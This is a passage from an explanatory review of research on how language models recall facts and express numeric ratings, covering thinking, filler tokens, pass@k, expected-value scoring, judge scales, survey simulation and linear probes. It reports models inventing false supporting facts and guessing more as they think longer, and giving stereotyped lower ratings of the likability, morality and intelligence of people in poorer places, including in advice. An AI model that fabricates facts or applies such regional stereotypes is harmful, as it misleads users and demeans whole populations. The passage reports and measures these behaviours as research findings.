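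Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.5% on the most popular actors without being given their names, so Maharjan and Liu overstate the case when they call the name a mandatory trigger for accurate recall. Their examples of models' reasoning show that a model can work out the name from the description, then use it to answer. A model is more likely to fail to identify a less familiar person.

None of these studies tested coordinates, so applying their results to GeoLLM is an inference. Most training text about a place uses its name, so an address is closer than a latitude and longitude to the form in which a model learned about the area. Coordinates may also work like a reverse question, since the map links in training text usually put a place's name before its coordinates.

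The comparison has a limit. To estimate population density from coordinates, a model must know which place the coordinates refer to and how densely populated that place is, and it may have stored only the second fact. If models lack detailed links between coordinates and cities, as Truong and colleagues conclude, better recall alone wouldn't let them answer from coordinates. Supplying the place's name removes the need for that link, so GeoLLM's results can't show whether the model failed to recall it or had never learned it.

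## Context the model writes for itself

When a prompt adds an address to a pair of coordinates, it is hard to tell whether the address reveals knowledge or supplies it. Thinking largely avoids this problem, because a model without search tools writes the extra text using only the question and its own weights. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this as an inequality. For a given question, let A be the correct answer, W the trained model and R the model's final response:

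I(A; R) ≤ I(A; W)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A model's response can't carry more information about the correct answer than the model already held, however long the model thinks. If thinking makes a model more accurate, its weights contained useful information that a direct answer didn't reflect, either the fact itself or enough related knowledge to infer it.

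Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models answer questions like "Who is the author of this book?" The reason is less clear than for a math problem, where each step builds on the one before, because such a question leaves nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to find out why thinking helps.

### Switching thinking on and off

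They used three models from 2025 that can answer with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes. Each model answered 2,000 questions 100 times each in both modes. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. The other half came from four EntityQuestions templates, which asked for the author of a work, a person's spouse, a musician's record label or the maker of a product.

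Thinking helped all three models on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and thinking didn't help more on the complex ones. But there were few complex questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

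### Measuring what a model can reach

Accuracy shows how often a model is right on a single attempt. To find out whether thinking also produces answers that a model would otherwise almost never give, the researchers used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are right. Then pass@1 is 0.02. The chance that ten answers picked at random include neither of the right ones is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

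In this experiment, the gap in pass@k between the model with thinking and the model without it often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only made the model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally, the model without thinking would catch up as k increased, because it would eventually produce the same answers. The researchers conclude that thinking brings out answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach.

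However, pass@k can make guessing look like knowledge. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of math problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Guessing randomly among them would give a pass@1 of 0.03 but a pass@100 of 0.97. On GeoLLM's 100-label population scale, random guessing would give a pass@100 of 0.63. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice tests from its pass@k results, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

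Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a given proportion of attempts. If one model is right half the time on every question, and another is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first has a pass@10 of 0.999, while the second still has 0.5. With the proposed measure and a threshold of 80%, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

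Gekhman and colleagues made lucky guesses less likely by choosing EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers, such as people's names. Some SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a year, which is easier to guess by chance. Thinking improved accuracy on a single attempt as well as pass@k. More varied guesses might explain some of the gain in pass@k, but variety alone wouldn't make a single attempt more accurate.

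### Meaningless text

To test whether the content of the thinking matters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0.206 | 0.457 |
| Filler | 0.262 | 0.554 |
| Real thinking | 0.279 | 0.569 |

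The last row leaves out 25 and 39 questions, so the comparison is approximate, but filler seems to have produced at least three quarters of the gain in accuracy. Part of this could have come from the mode, since a model might answer better in the mode that its training used more. To check this, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once. The model did worse than when the sentence was repeated, so the length of the filler mattered too.

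Filler can help because a model processes every token through all its layers, and each token can draw on the ones before it. Even meaningless tokens between the question and the answer therefore let the model do more computation on the question. This extra computation happens in parallel, and no token passes through more layers than before. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cautions that inserting tokens also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the model attends to them, so extra computation may not be the only cause.

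Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar effects in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", adding 100 or more dots or counting numbers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the extra tokens to process the question. In a related task that asked for the sum of two facts, even when the answer was wrong, the hidden states at the filler positions often contained both facts but not their sum. Some of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from better arithmetic instead of better recall. Better arithmetic can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, whose questions involve none.

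On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens, then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real thinking on a combined score that gives large values of k more weight, so the content of the thinking seems to matter most for answers the model rarely reaches.

### Related facts

The thinking rarely contained a logical derivation. More often, the model listed possible answers, planned a search it couldn't carry out, or mentioned facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues propose that these facts make the answer easier to recall. They call this effect *factual priming*, after a theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier for people to remember.

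They tested this by extracting the facts from the thinking and giving them back to the model as context, with thinking turned off. The list couldn't be allowed to give away the answer, so they filtered it in three steps, using a language model each time:

1. They removed facts that only repeated the question.
2. They removed any statement that linked the correct answer to the question.
3. They did the same for the answer the model had actually given, which was sometimes different.

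When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but kept the facts about the earlier ones. Given only those facts, with thinking off, the model again answered Birendra. When the facts were replaced with a meaningless sentence repeated to a similar length, it named the seventh king.

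On both question sets, adding the facts to the prompt recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and did much better than adding meaningless text of similar length. When the facts replaced the model's thinking instead, results on EntityQuestions matched those of full thinking, with far less text.

The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in a different context, which might have served as hints, so the researchers also tried removing every fact that contained the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text. The experiment shows that the content of the thinking helps, but some of the facts may have helped because the model had already recalled the answer and then wrote facts that pointed to it without naming it.

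Filler recovered most of the improvement in accuracy on a single attempt, and the facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The two effects must therefore overlap, so these results don't separate their contributions to the gain.

Thinking may also help by changing the words just before the answer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a model recalled 2% of the facts it was trained on when the request repeated only the last word before the answer in the training sentence, and 97% when it repeated the last four. Adding an unrelated passage before the request didn't change which requests worked. A model that thinks before answering can write its own lead-in, and may happen on wording close to what it learned.

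### Invented facts

The facts in a model's thinking can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 attempts at each question. They compared attempts whose facts were all correct with those with at least one false fact. The table shows how often the final answer was right in each group.

| Facts in the thinking | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
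|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, plotting the accuracy of those with false facts against the accuracy of those without, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes through zero, a slope of 1 would mean that false facts had no effect on accuracy.

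A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group. If every question had only ten attempts without false facts, and true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope would be about 0.83 even if false facts had no effect. With 50 attempts, it would be about 0.96.

The size of the effect is clearer from a simulation in the same study, which calculated how accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash would be if it answered each question using only certain attempts.

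| Attempts used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Preferring attempts without invented facts raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points, or 12.2% and 5.1% in relative terms. This comparison counts every question equally, so easy questions can't inflate the result as they can in the first comparison. On SimpleQA-Verified, most of the gain came from choosing attempts that stated any facts at all. The method would be hard to use in practice because checking the facts requires web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead.

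It is also unclear whether false facts cause wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues describe the wrong answer coming first and the false details following. In one case, the open model gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Inserting false facts into otherwise correct thinking would test cause and effect more directly.

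Some of the invented facts appear where the model knows the correct fact but fails to recall it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) traced wrong answers to the false statements behind them, then asked the same model about each fact separately. The model got the fact right in nearly 70% of the cases with errors in the reasoning.

The same risk applies to coordinates. A model could write its own version of GeoLLM's prompt by first naming the place and then recalling facts about it, but those facts would mislead the model if it had named the wrong town, as GPT-4.1 did with Emure-Ekiti.

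### When more thinking doesn't help

Zhao and colleagues gave models 800 questions from SimpleQA, the original version of SimpleQA-Verified. They prompted the models in this table to answer only if they were sure. The remaining responses were refusals.

| Model | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
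| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

Thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers but also many more wrong ones, because it refused less often. Qwen3-14B's accuracy did not improve, perhaps because it had not stored the facts.

More thinking brought little further benefit. Most of the 14 models showed no consistent improvement in accuracy across three tests. At its highest setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points with more thinking, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. A little thinking may be enough for a model to recall what it can, and further thinking may mainly make it guess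 more often.

Thinking also does little to improve some kinds of estimates. In *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a reasoning model was not consistently better than a similar model without thinking at estimating statistics about US counties and companies. It did do much better on the three county statistics that the other model estimated worst.

These results don't show that improving a model's reasoning makes it less reliable on facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no well-matched comparison that established such a trade-off.

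### Training models to recall

Developers have mostly used math and programming problems to train models to think, which may not teach the models to search their own memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (February 2026), Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. On two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the phrase raised scores by 0.8 points on average. On math problems, it slightly lowered the scores of three models. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models don't do their best thinking on factual questions by default.

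The evidence for this is modest, because the gains are small and GPT-5.2, the strongest model, gained 1.2 points on math, slightly more than on either set of factual questions. The effect of training is stronger evidence that there was room to improve. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the content of the thinking. The table shows how often the model's answer contained the correct one.

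| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The improvement on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. The gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA were smaller than on TriviaQA, but they suggest that the model learned something more general than how to answer TriviaQA questions. Training the model on its own successful thinking instead of using reinforcement learning raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

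It isn't clear that the trained model searched its memory more thoroughly. Its thinking on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often stated the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one immediately wrote Rudyard Kipling.

*Beyond Reasoning* also used reinforcement learning for its training without thinking. This training gave three models with 7 or 8 billion weights an average relative gain of about 27%. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models can't have learned the answers to the remaining test questions during this training.

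After training, the models did about as well on their first or second attempt as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before it. By 256 attempts, the untrained models had almost caught up. On Natural Questions, training also fixed 6–13% of the failures for which the untrained model had given no right answer in 128 attempts. The untrained model may already have been able to give those answers, because a model that gives a right answer 1% of the time has a 28% chance of never giving it in 128 attempts.

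On SimpleQA, where the three models started at 4–5%, training improved none of them by more than a percentage point and made two slightly worse. The models may not have stored the facts SimpleQA tests, or they may have produced correct answers too rarely for training to reinforce them.

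## What is lost when the answer must be a number

Thinking can help a model recall that a neighborhood is crowded, but in a rating task it must still express this as a number, such as 6.7 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Several ratings may be plausible given what it recalls, but it writes only one. The meaning of a 6.7 may also be unclear to the model.

### The probabilities behind a rating

A model writes 6.7 one token at a time, and before the first it gives a probability to every digit. Software that always picks the likeliest token keeps the winning digit and throws the other probabilities away. With access to log-probabilities, researchers can use all of them by calculating the *expected value* of the first digit:

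E = Σ d × P(d)

Here d is a digit and P(d) is its probability. Suppose a model rates the population density of two places as follows.

| | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Likeliest digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Place B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 6 | 6.4 |

The model leans toward a higher density for Place B, but the most likely first digit is 6 for both places. The ratings might still differ in the decimal digit, but the model writes that digit after the 6, so neither rating can exceed 6.9.

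The expected value loses information too. A model that splits its probability evenly between 5 and 7 has an expected value of 6.0, the same as a model that puts all its probability on 6.

### Ratings without training examples

GeoLLM's models learned the rating scale from fine-tuning. Four months later, in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (February 2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues tried to get ratings from models without any training examples. The GeoLLM prompt alone mostly got no answer, so they put three sentences in front of it. These told the model that the location was a random sample from all populated places on Earth, that the rating should be relative to all those places, and that it should reply only in the form "My answer is X.X."

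With these sentences, the models answered almost every time. GPT-4 Turbo rated the density of the building on 6th Avenue at 9.5. The second sentence probably helps with accuracy as well as with getting an answer, because it makes clear that the scale compares places with one another. But the researchers didn't test the sentences separately.

The table compares the most likely rating with the expected value of the first digit for 2,000 places. It shows Spearman's ρ between the ratings and the true values. The last column gives the average distance between GPT-3.5's most likely ratings and their mean, in points on the scale.

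| Quantity | GPT-4 Turbo, likeliest | GPT-4 Turbo, expected | GPT-3.5, likeliest | GPT-3.5, expected | Spread of GPT-3.5's likeliest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Built-up area | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Light at night | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| Population density | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| Precipitation | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
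| Temperature | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The expected value did better than the most likely rating in all twelve comparisons. For GPT-3.5, it helped most where the most likely ratings were most tightly bunched. Its temperature ratings were on average less than half a point from their mean, which means many places must have shared a rating, and the expected value could rank those places. GPT-4 Turbo's results don't show the same pattern, so bunching can't be the whole explanation.

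The choice of method even changed which model looked better. On temperature, GPT-3.5 was well behind GPT-4 Turbo when judged by its most likely ratings, but slightly ahead when judged by expected values.

The results are further evidence that the first fine-tuning examples in GeoLLM mainly taught GPT-3.5 the task and the scale. On population density, GPT-3.5's expected values had an r² of 0.62 with no training examples, while in GeoLLM it needed fine-tuning on 100 places to reach about the same score. The test places may have differed, but a short explanation and a better way of reading the answer seem to have helped about as much as 100 labeled examples.

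The models still consistently ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, although Manvi and colleagues point out that the models can state the populations of these areas when asked. The models may have failed to convert what they knew into a position on the scale, or they may have known the population of a country or city but not how crowded a particular place within it was.

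### Judging texts instead of places

Developers often have one model grade another's writing, and they face the same choice there between the most likely score and the expected value. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods in 120 cases covering different models, prompts and tests. The expected value was more accurate in 92.

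In one test, a model rated two texts separately from 1 to 9, and researchers checked whether the text people preferred got the higher rating. A tie counted as half right. Replacing the most likely rating with the expected value, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most likely ratings were tied for 17% of the pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. On these pairs, the expected values favored the preferred text about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the discarded probabilities contained information about which text was better.

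A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. When the scale ran from 1 to 99, Llama's share of ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. GPT-4o may have kept giving a few familiar numbers.

Asking for a short explanation before the rating made the probabilities less useful. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution over ratings fell from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. When the distribution's expected value served as the rating, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. GPT-4o's most likely ratings became slightly more accurate. Thinking can help a model recall a fact and still make its rating less informative. The researchers used only one explanation per text, so averaging the ratings from several explanations might recover some of the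 loss.

Taking expected values also makes a model's scores agree more often with its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from 1 to 5 that Llama 3.1 70B gave two texts with its choice between them. The scores and choices conflicted 23.3% of the time. Having the model score on a finer scale and taking the expected value reduced this to 14.9%. The measure counts equal scores as a conflict if the model prefers one of the texts, so part of the improvement comes from breaking ties.

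### Scales without a fixed meaning

A rating of 6.7 has no meaning until someone says what the scale compares, and even then a model may use the numbers unevenly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen different scales, without changing anything else in the prompt. After they converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the score the same answer received on a scale from 0 to 5.

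Some of this is random variation between runs. For the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the researchers report that 28.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points in one analysis and 13.8% in another, on the same set of questions. But chance can't explain their most extreme result. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points, while on an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. A likely reason is that the model writes 7.0 for an excellent answer on both scales, which is full marks on the first but only 80% on the second.

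Few researchers would use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and GeoLLM's scale from 0.0 to 9.9 is much closer to what people normally use. Spearman's ρ is also unaffected by any shift that keeps the places in the same order, which is one reason Manvi and colleagues chose it. They argue that a model given no examples has no definition of a 5.1 or an 8.3 for a particular topic, so its ranking of places is more informative than its ratings.

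Models also tend to avoid parts of a scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes tests on political science data in which models gave most texts one of a few preferred scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided extreme ratings. Models built to choose among labels have a similar problem. In the essay-grading tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5. Each of the five judges based on Jev, a decision model, put at most 9.3% of its ratings at those levels on any trait.

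If a model gives both the best and second-best essays a 3, the written scores hide a difference that it may have detected. The expected value, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, can reveal the difference if the probabilities reflect it. It doesn't correct the scale, so the average may still be too low or too high.

### Stereotypes that the written rating hides

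Better elicitation doesn't always bring out something true. Manvi and colleagues also had the models rate how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hardworking the residents of each place were. These ratings have no true values, and they argue that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate places at random, or refuse. They compared the ratings with infant survival, which tends to be higher in richer places. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the two.

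| Quality of residents | GPT-4 Turbo, likeliest | GPT-4 Turbo, expected | GPT-3.5, likeliest | GPT-3.5, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Attractiveness | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Morality | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Work ethic | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The correlation was positive in every case, and using the expected value made it stronger in all ten comparisons. The change was largest for GPT-4 Turbo, which gave nearly every place the same rating for intelligence, with an average distance from the mean of 0.03 points. The probabilities behind these ratings still favored richer places, although the ratings alone would have suggested that the model treated places alike.

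A strong correlation doesn't mean that the differences are large. Even with expected values, GPT-4 Turbo's intelligence ratings were on average only 0.07 points from their mean. To take this into account, the researchers define a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. A model therefore gets a low score if it refuses often or gives nearly the same rating every time. When calculated from the most likely ratings and averaged over the five qualities, the score was 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.54 for Gemini Pro.

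Because the models had to give a rating, they might have fallen back on a general impression of how developed a place was. To check whether this happens with any unanswerable question, the researchers also asked about quantities that hardly depend on location, such as residents' body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the sun. The models' ratings agreed little on these quantities but clearly on the qualities of residents. The stereotypes therefore seem to be specific associations that the models learned in training.

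A test that uses only the written ratings can miss bias that is still present in the model's probabilities. When the researchers removed the address from the prompt, the correlation for GPT-3.5's most likely ratings of attractiveness fell from 0.50 to 0.34, but the correlation for the expected values stayed at 0.56. The coordinates and the names of nearby places still indicated the region. Someone who saw only the written ratings might wrongly conclude that the address was largely responsible for the bias.

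The same preferences appeared in questions that people might actually ask when seeking advice. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes. It chose Africa in all 30 attempts for safaris, wildlife and deserts, but in none of the 50 attempts for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hardworking people.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same bias. In November 2026, Wongso and colleagues reported that all six of their decision models gave poorer places lower ratings on all five qualities. They attribute most of this to the underlying general-purpose models. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), six models rated people from different regions on a 5-point scale. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated regions was at least 1 point for every trait and reached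 3 points, which is large enough to see without log-probabilities. A 1-point gap could come from a single unusual rating, but the standard deviation between regions was also above 0.5 in more than half of the 48 model-trait combinations.

Telling a model where a user is can also affect answers that have nothing to do with geography. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, told models which country a user was in and then made requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time." Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the country in up to 31.7% of its answers, compared with 0.04% when the prompt gave no location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in up to 16.0%. When the researchers replaced the country with "Unknown", Llama sometimes treated the word as a place name and wrote about "Unknown locals".

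This study shows that a model may use a detail just because it is in the prompt. An address that helps a model estimate population density could therefore also influence answers that shouldn't depend on the address. However, the study counted place names and didn't measure stereotypes, and mentioning a user's country is often harmless.

### Answering in words first

If a model uses a scale badly, researchers can let it answer in words and convert the words into a number afterward. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 market research surveys in which 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the part of each respondent, using details such as age and income.

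When asked for a number directly, the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Real people mostly answered 4 or 5. Prompts that encouraged higher ratings made the overall distribution slightly more realistic but made the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

The alternative, *semantic similarity rating*, works as follows:

1. The model writes a short answer to the question of how likely it is to buy the product, such as "I'd probably buy it."
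2. The researchers write five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, ranging from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
3. An embedding model converts the answer and the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Software then calculates the *cosine similarity* between the answer and each statement, which is higher when the meanings are closer.
4. The software subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from each one, then divides by the total to get a probability for each rating.
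5. It repeats this with six sets of reference statements and averages the results.

If s(r) is the similarity to the statement for rating r, and s(min) is the lowest of the five, the fourth step is

p(r) = [s(r) − s(min)] / Σ[s(k) − s(min)]

where the sum is over all five ratings k. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.56. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, which add up to 0.20. The probabilities are therefore 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the expected rating is 3.9.

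The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the same model read its written answer and converted it to a rating. They compared the methods on two measures. Distribution match is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and simulated ratings, so 1 is a perfect match. Product agreement is the correlation between the products' average real and simulated ratings, as a percentage of the correlation between the average ratings from two halves of the real respondents.

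| Method | GPT-4o, distribution match | GPT-4o, product agreement | Gemini, distribution match | Gemini, product agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Written answer, rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| Written answer, semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

Having the model rate its own written answer, without the similarity calculation, produced about three quarters of the total improvement in distribution match for GPT-4o and half for Gemini. However, the prompt for this step included example statements with the ratings they should get, and the researchers found that the model's ratings bunched together without these examples. The gain may therefore come from explaining the scale as well as from letting the model answer in words.

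The effect on product agreement was less consistent. The table covers products shown as images. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the product descriptions, direct ratings reached 90% and semantic similarity 83%. The direct ratings bunched at 3, but the occasional 2 or 4 was enough to show which products were more appealing.

A realistic distribution can also hide a lack of information. When Gemini received no details about the respondents, its distribution match rose to 0.91, but its product agreement fell to 16%. Real people gave similar ratings to all the products, so a method that produces mostly 4s and 5s will match them well even if it can't distinguish the products. The formula also helps to produce a realistic spread by dividing each answer among several ratings, so the ratings would vary even if every simulated respondent wrote the same sentence. The researchers adjusted the reference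 statements by hand for these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others.

### How accurate the conversion is

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion from text to ratings separately. On 69 written survey answers, semantic similarity gave the correct rating 65–67% of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same answers correctly 87% of the time, and GPT-4o 83%. One person decided which ratings were correct, so the figures might be somewhat different with another rater.

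In a second test, Claude wrote 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating. When Claude then rated these answers, its errors had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for semantic similarity. GPT-4o's errors on the same answers had a variance of 0.23, so Claude grading its own work does not explain the low figure. Vera Pichardo calls this "variance compression" and concludes that ratings from language models are artificially precise.

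The low variance is in the errors, not the ratings, so it mostly means that the ratings were closer to the intended ones, not that they bunched at 3. Claude's ratings were exactly right for 73% of the answers, and those from semantic similarity for 50%. Claude had a consistent bias, rating the answers 0.23 points too low on average, while semantic similarity was only 0.08 points too high. Semantic similarity's errors largely cancel out, so it can reproduce the distribution of a whole survey while often getting individual answers wrong.

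Language models are therefore good at placing a written opinion on a scale. The bunching that Maier and colleagues observed seems to arise mainly when a model has to give a number without first putting an opinion into words. This is consistent with the finding that an explanation narrows a model's probabilities, because a model can become more certain about each case while its ratings vary more across cases.

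Even if the conversion is accurate, a model can match human answers without knowing much about the people or the topic. Questions in the same survey are often similar, so someone who agrees with one statement will probably agree with another like it. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) measured how well this similarity alone predicts answers. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small some of a person's answers and had them predict the rest. The baseline was a simple program that chose whichever answer was closest in meaning to one the person had already given.

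In a survey about automated vehicles, all three models beat the baseline, whether they were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. In a survey about light electric vehicles, their advantage was smaller, and with 20% of the answers they did no better than the baseline. Only the first survey's data is public, so its answers may have been in the models' training data. The training data may also have included more about automated vehicles, which researchers have studied more widely.

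## Reading the model's internal states instead of its answers

Averaging the probabilities behind a rating recovers some of what the written number leaves out, but it still relies on the model to turn what it has recalled into digits. Researchers with access to the model's hidden states can skip that step by fitting a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates the quantity directly from those states. If the probe is more accurate than the model's answers, the model may hold information that it fails to express. But the probe may also have learned something from its training examples, and most arguments about probing are about how much of its accuracy comes from them.

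### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model holds the latitudes of places. They take four steps:

1. They give the model a place's name as the prompt.
2. They record the hidden state at the last token, from one chosen layer. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. They use the last token because the model reads from left to right, so only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole name.
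3. They repeat this for thousands of places with known latitudes and fit a formula that calculates latitude from the hidden state.
4. They test the formula on places they left out of the fitting.

The formula multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If the hidden state contains the numbers h₁ to h_d, the estimate is

ŷ = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimize

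Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The first part is the squared error on the training places. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 4,096 weights and only 50 training places, countless formulas would fit those places perfectly and most would fail on new ones. The penalty favors formulas with small weights, which usually do better. If A is a table with one row of hidden-state numbers for each place, and y is the list of true values, the solution (leaving out the constant w₀) is

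w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

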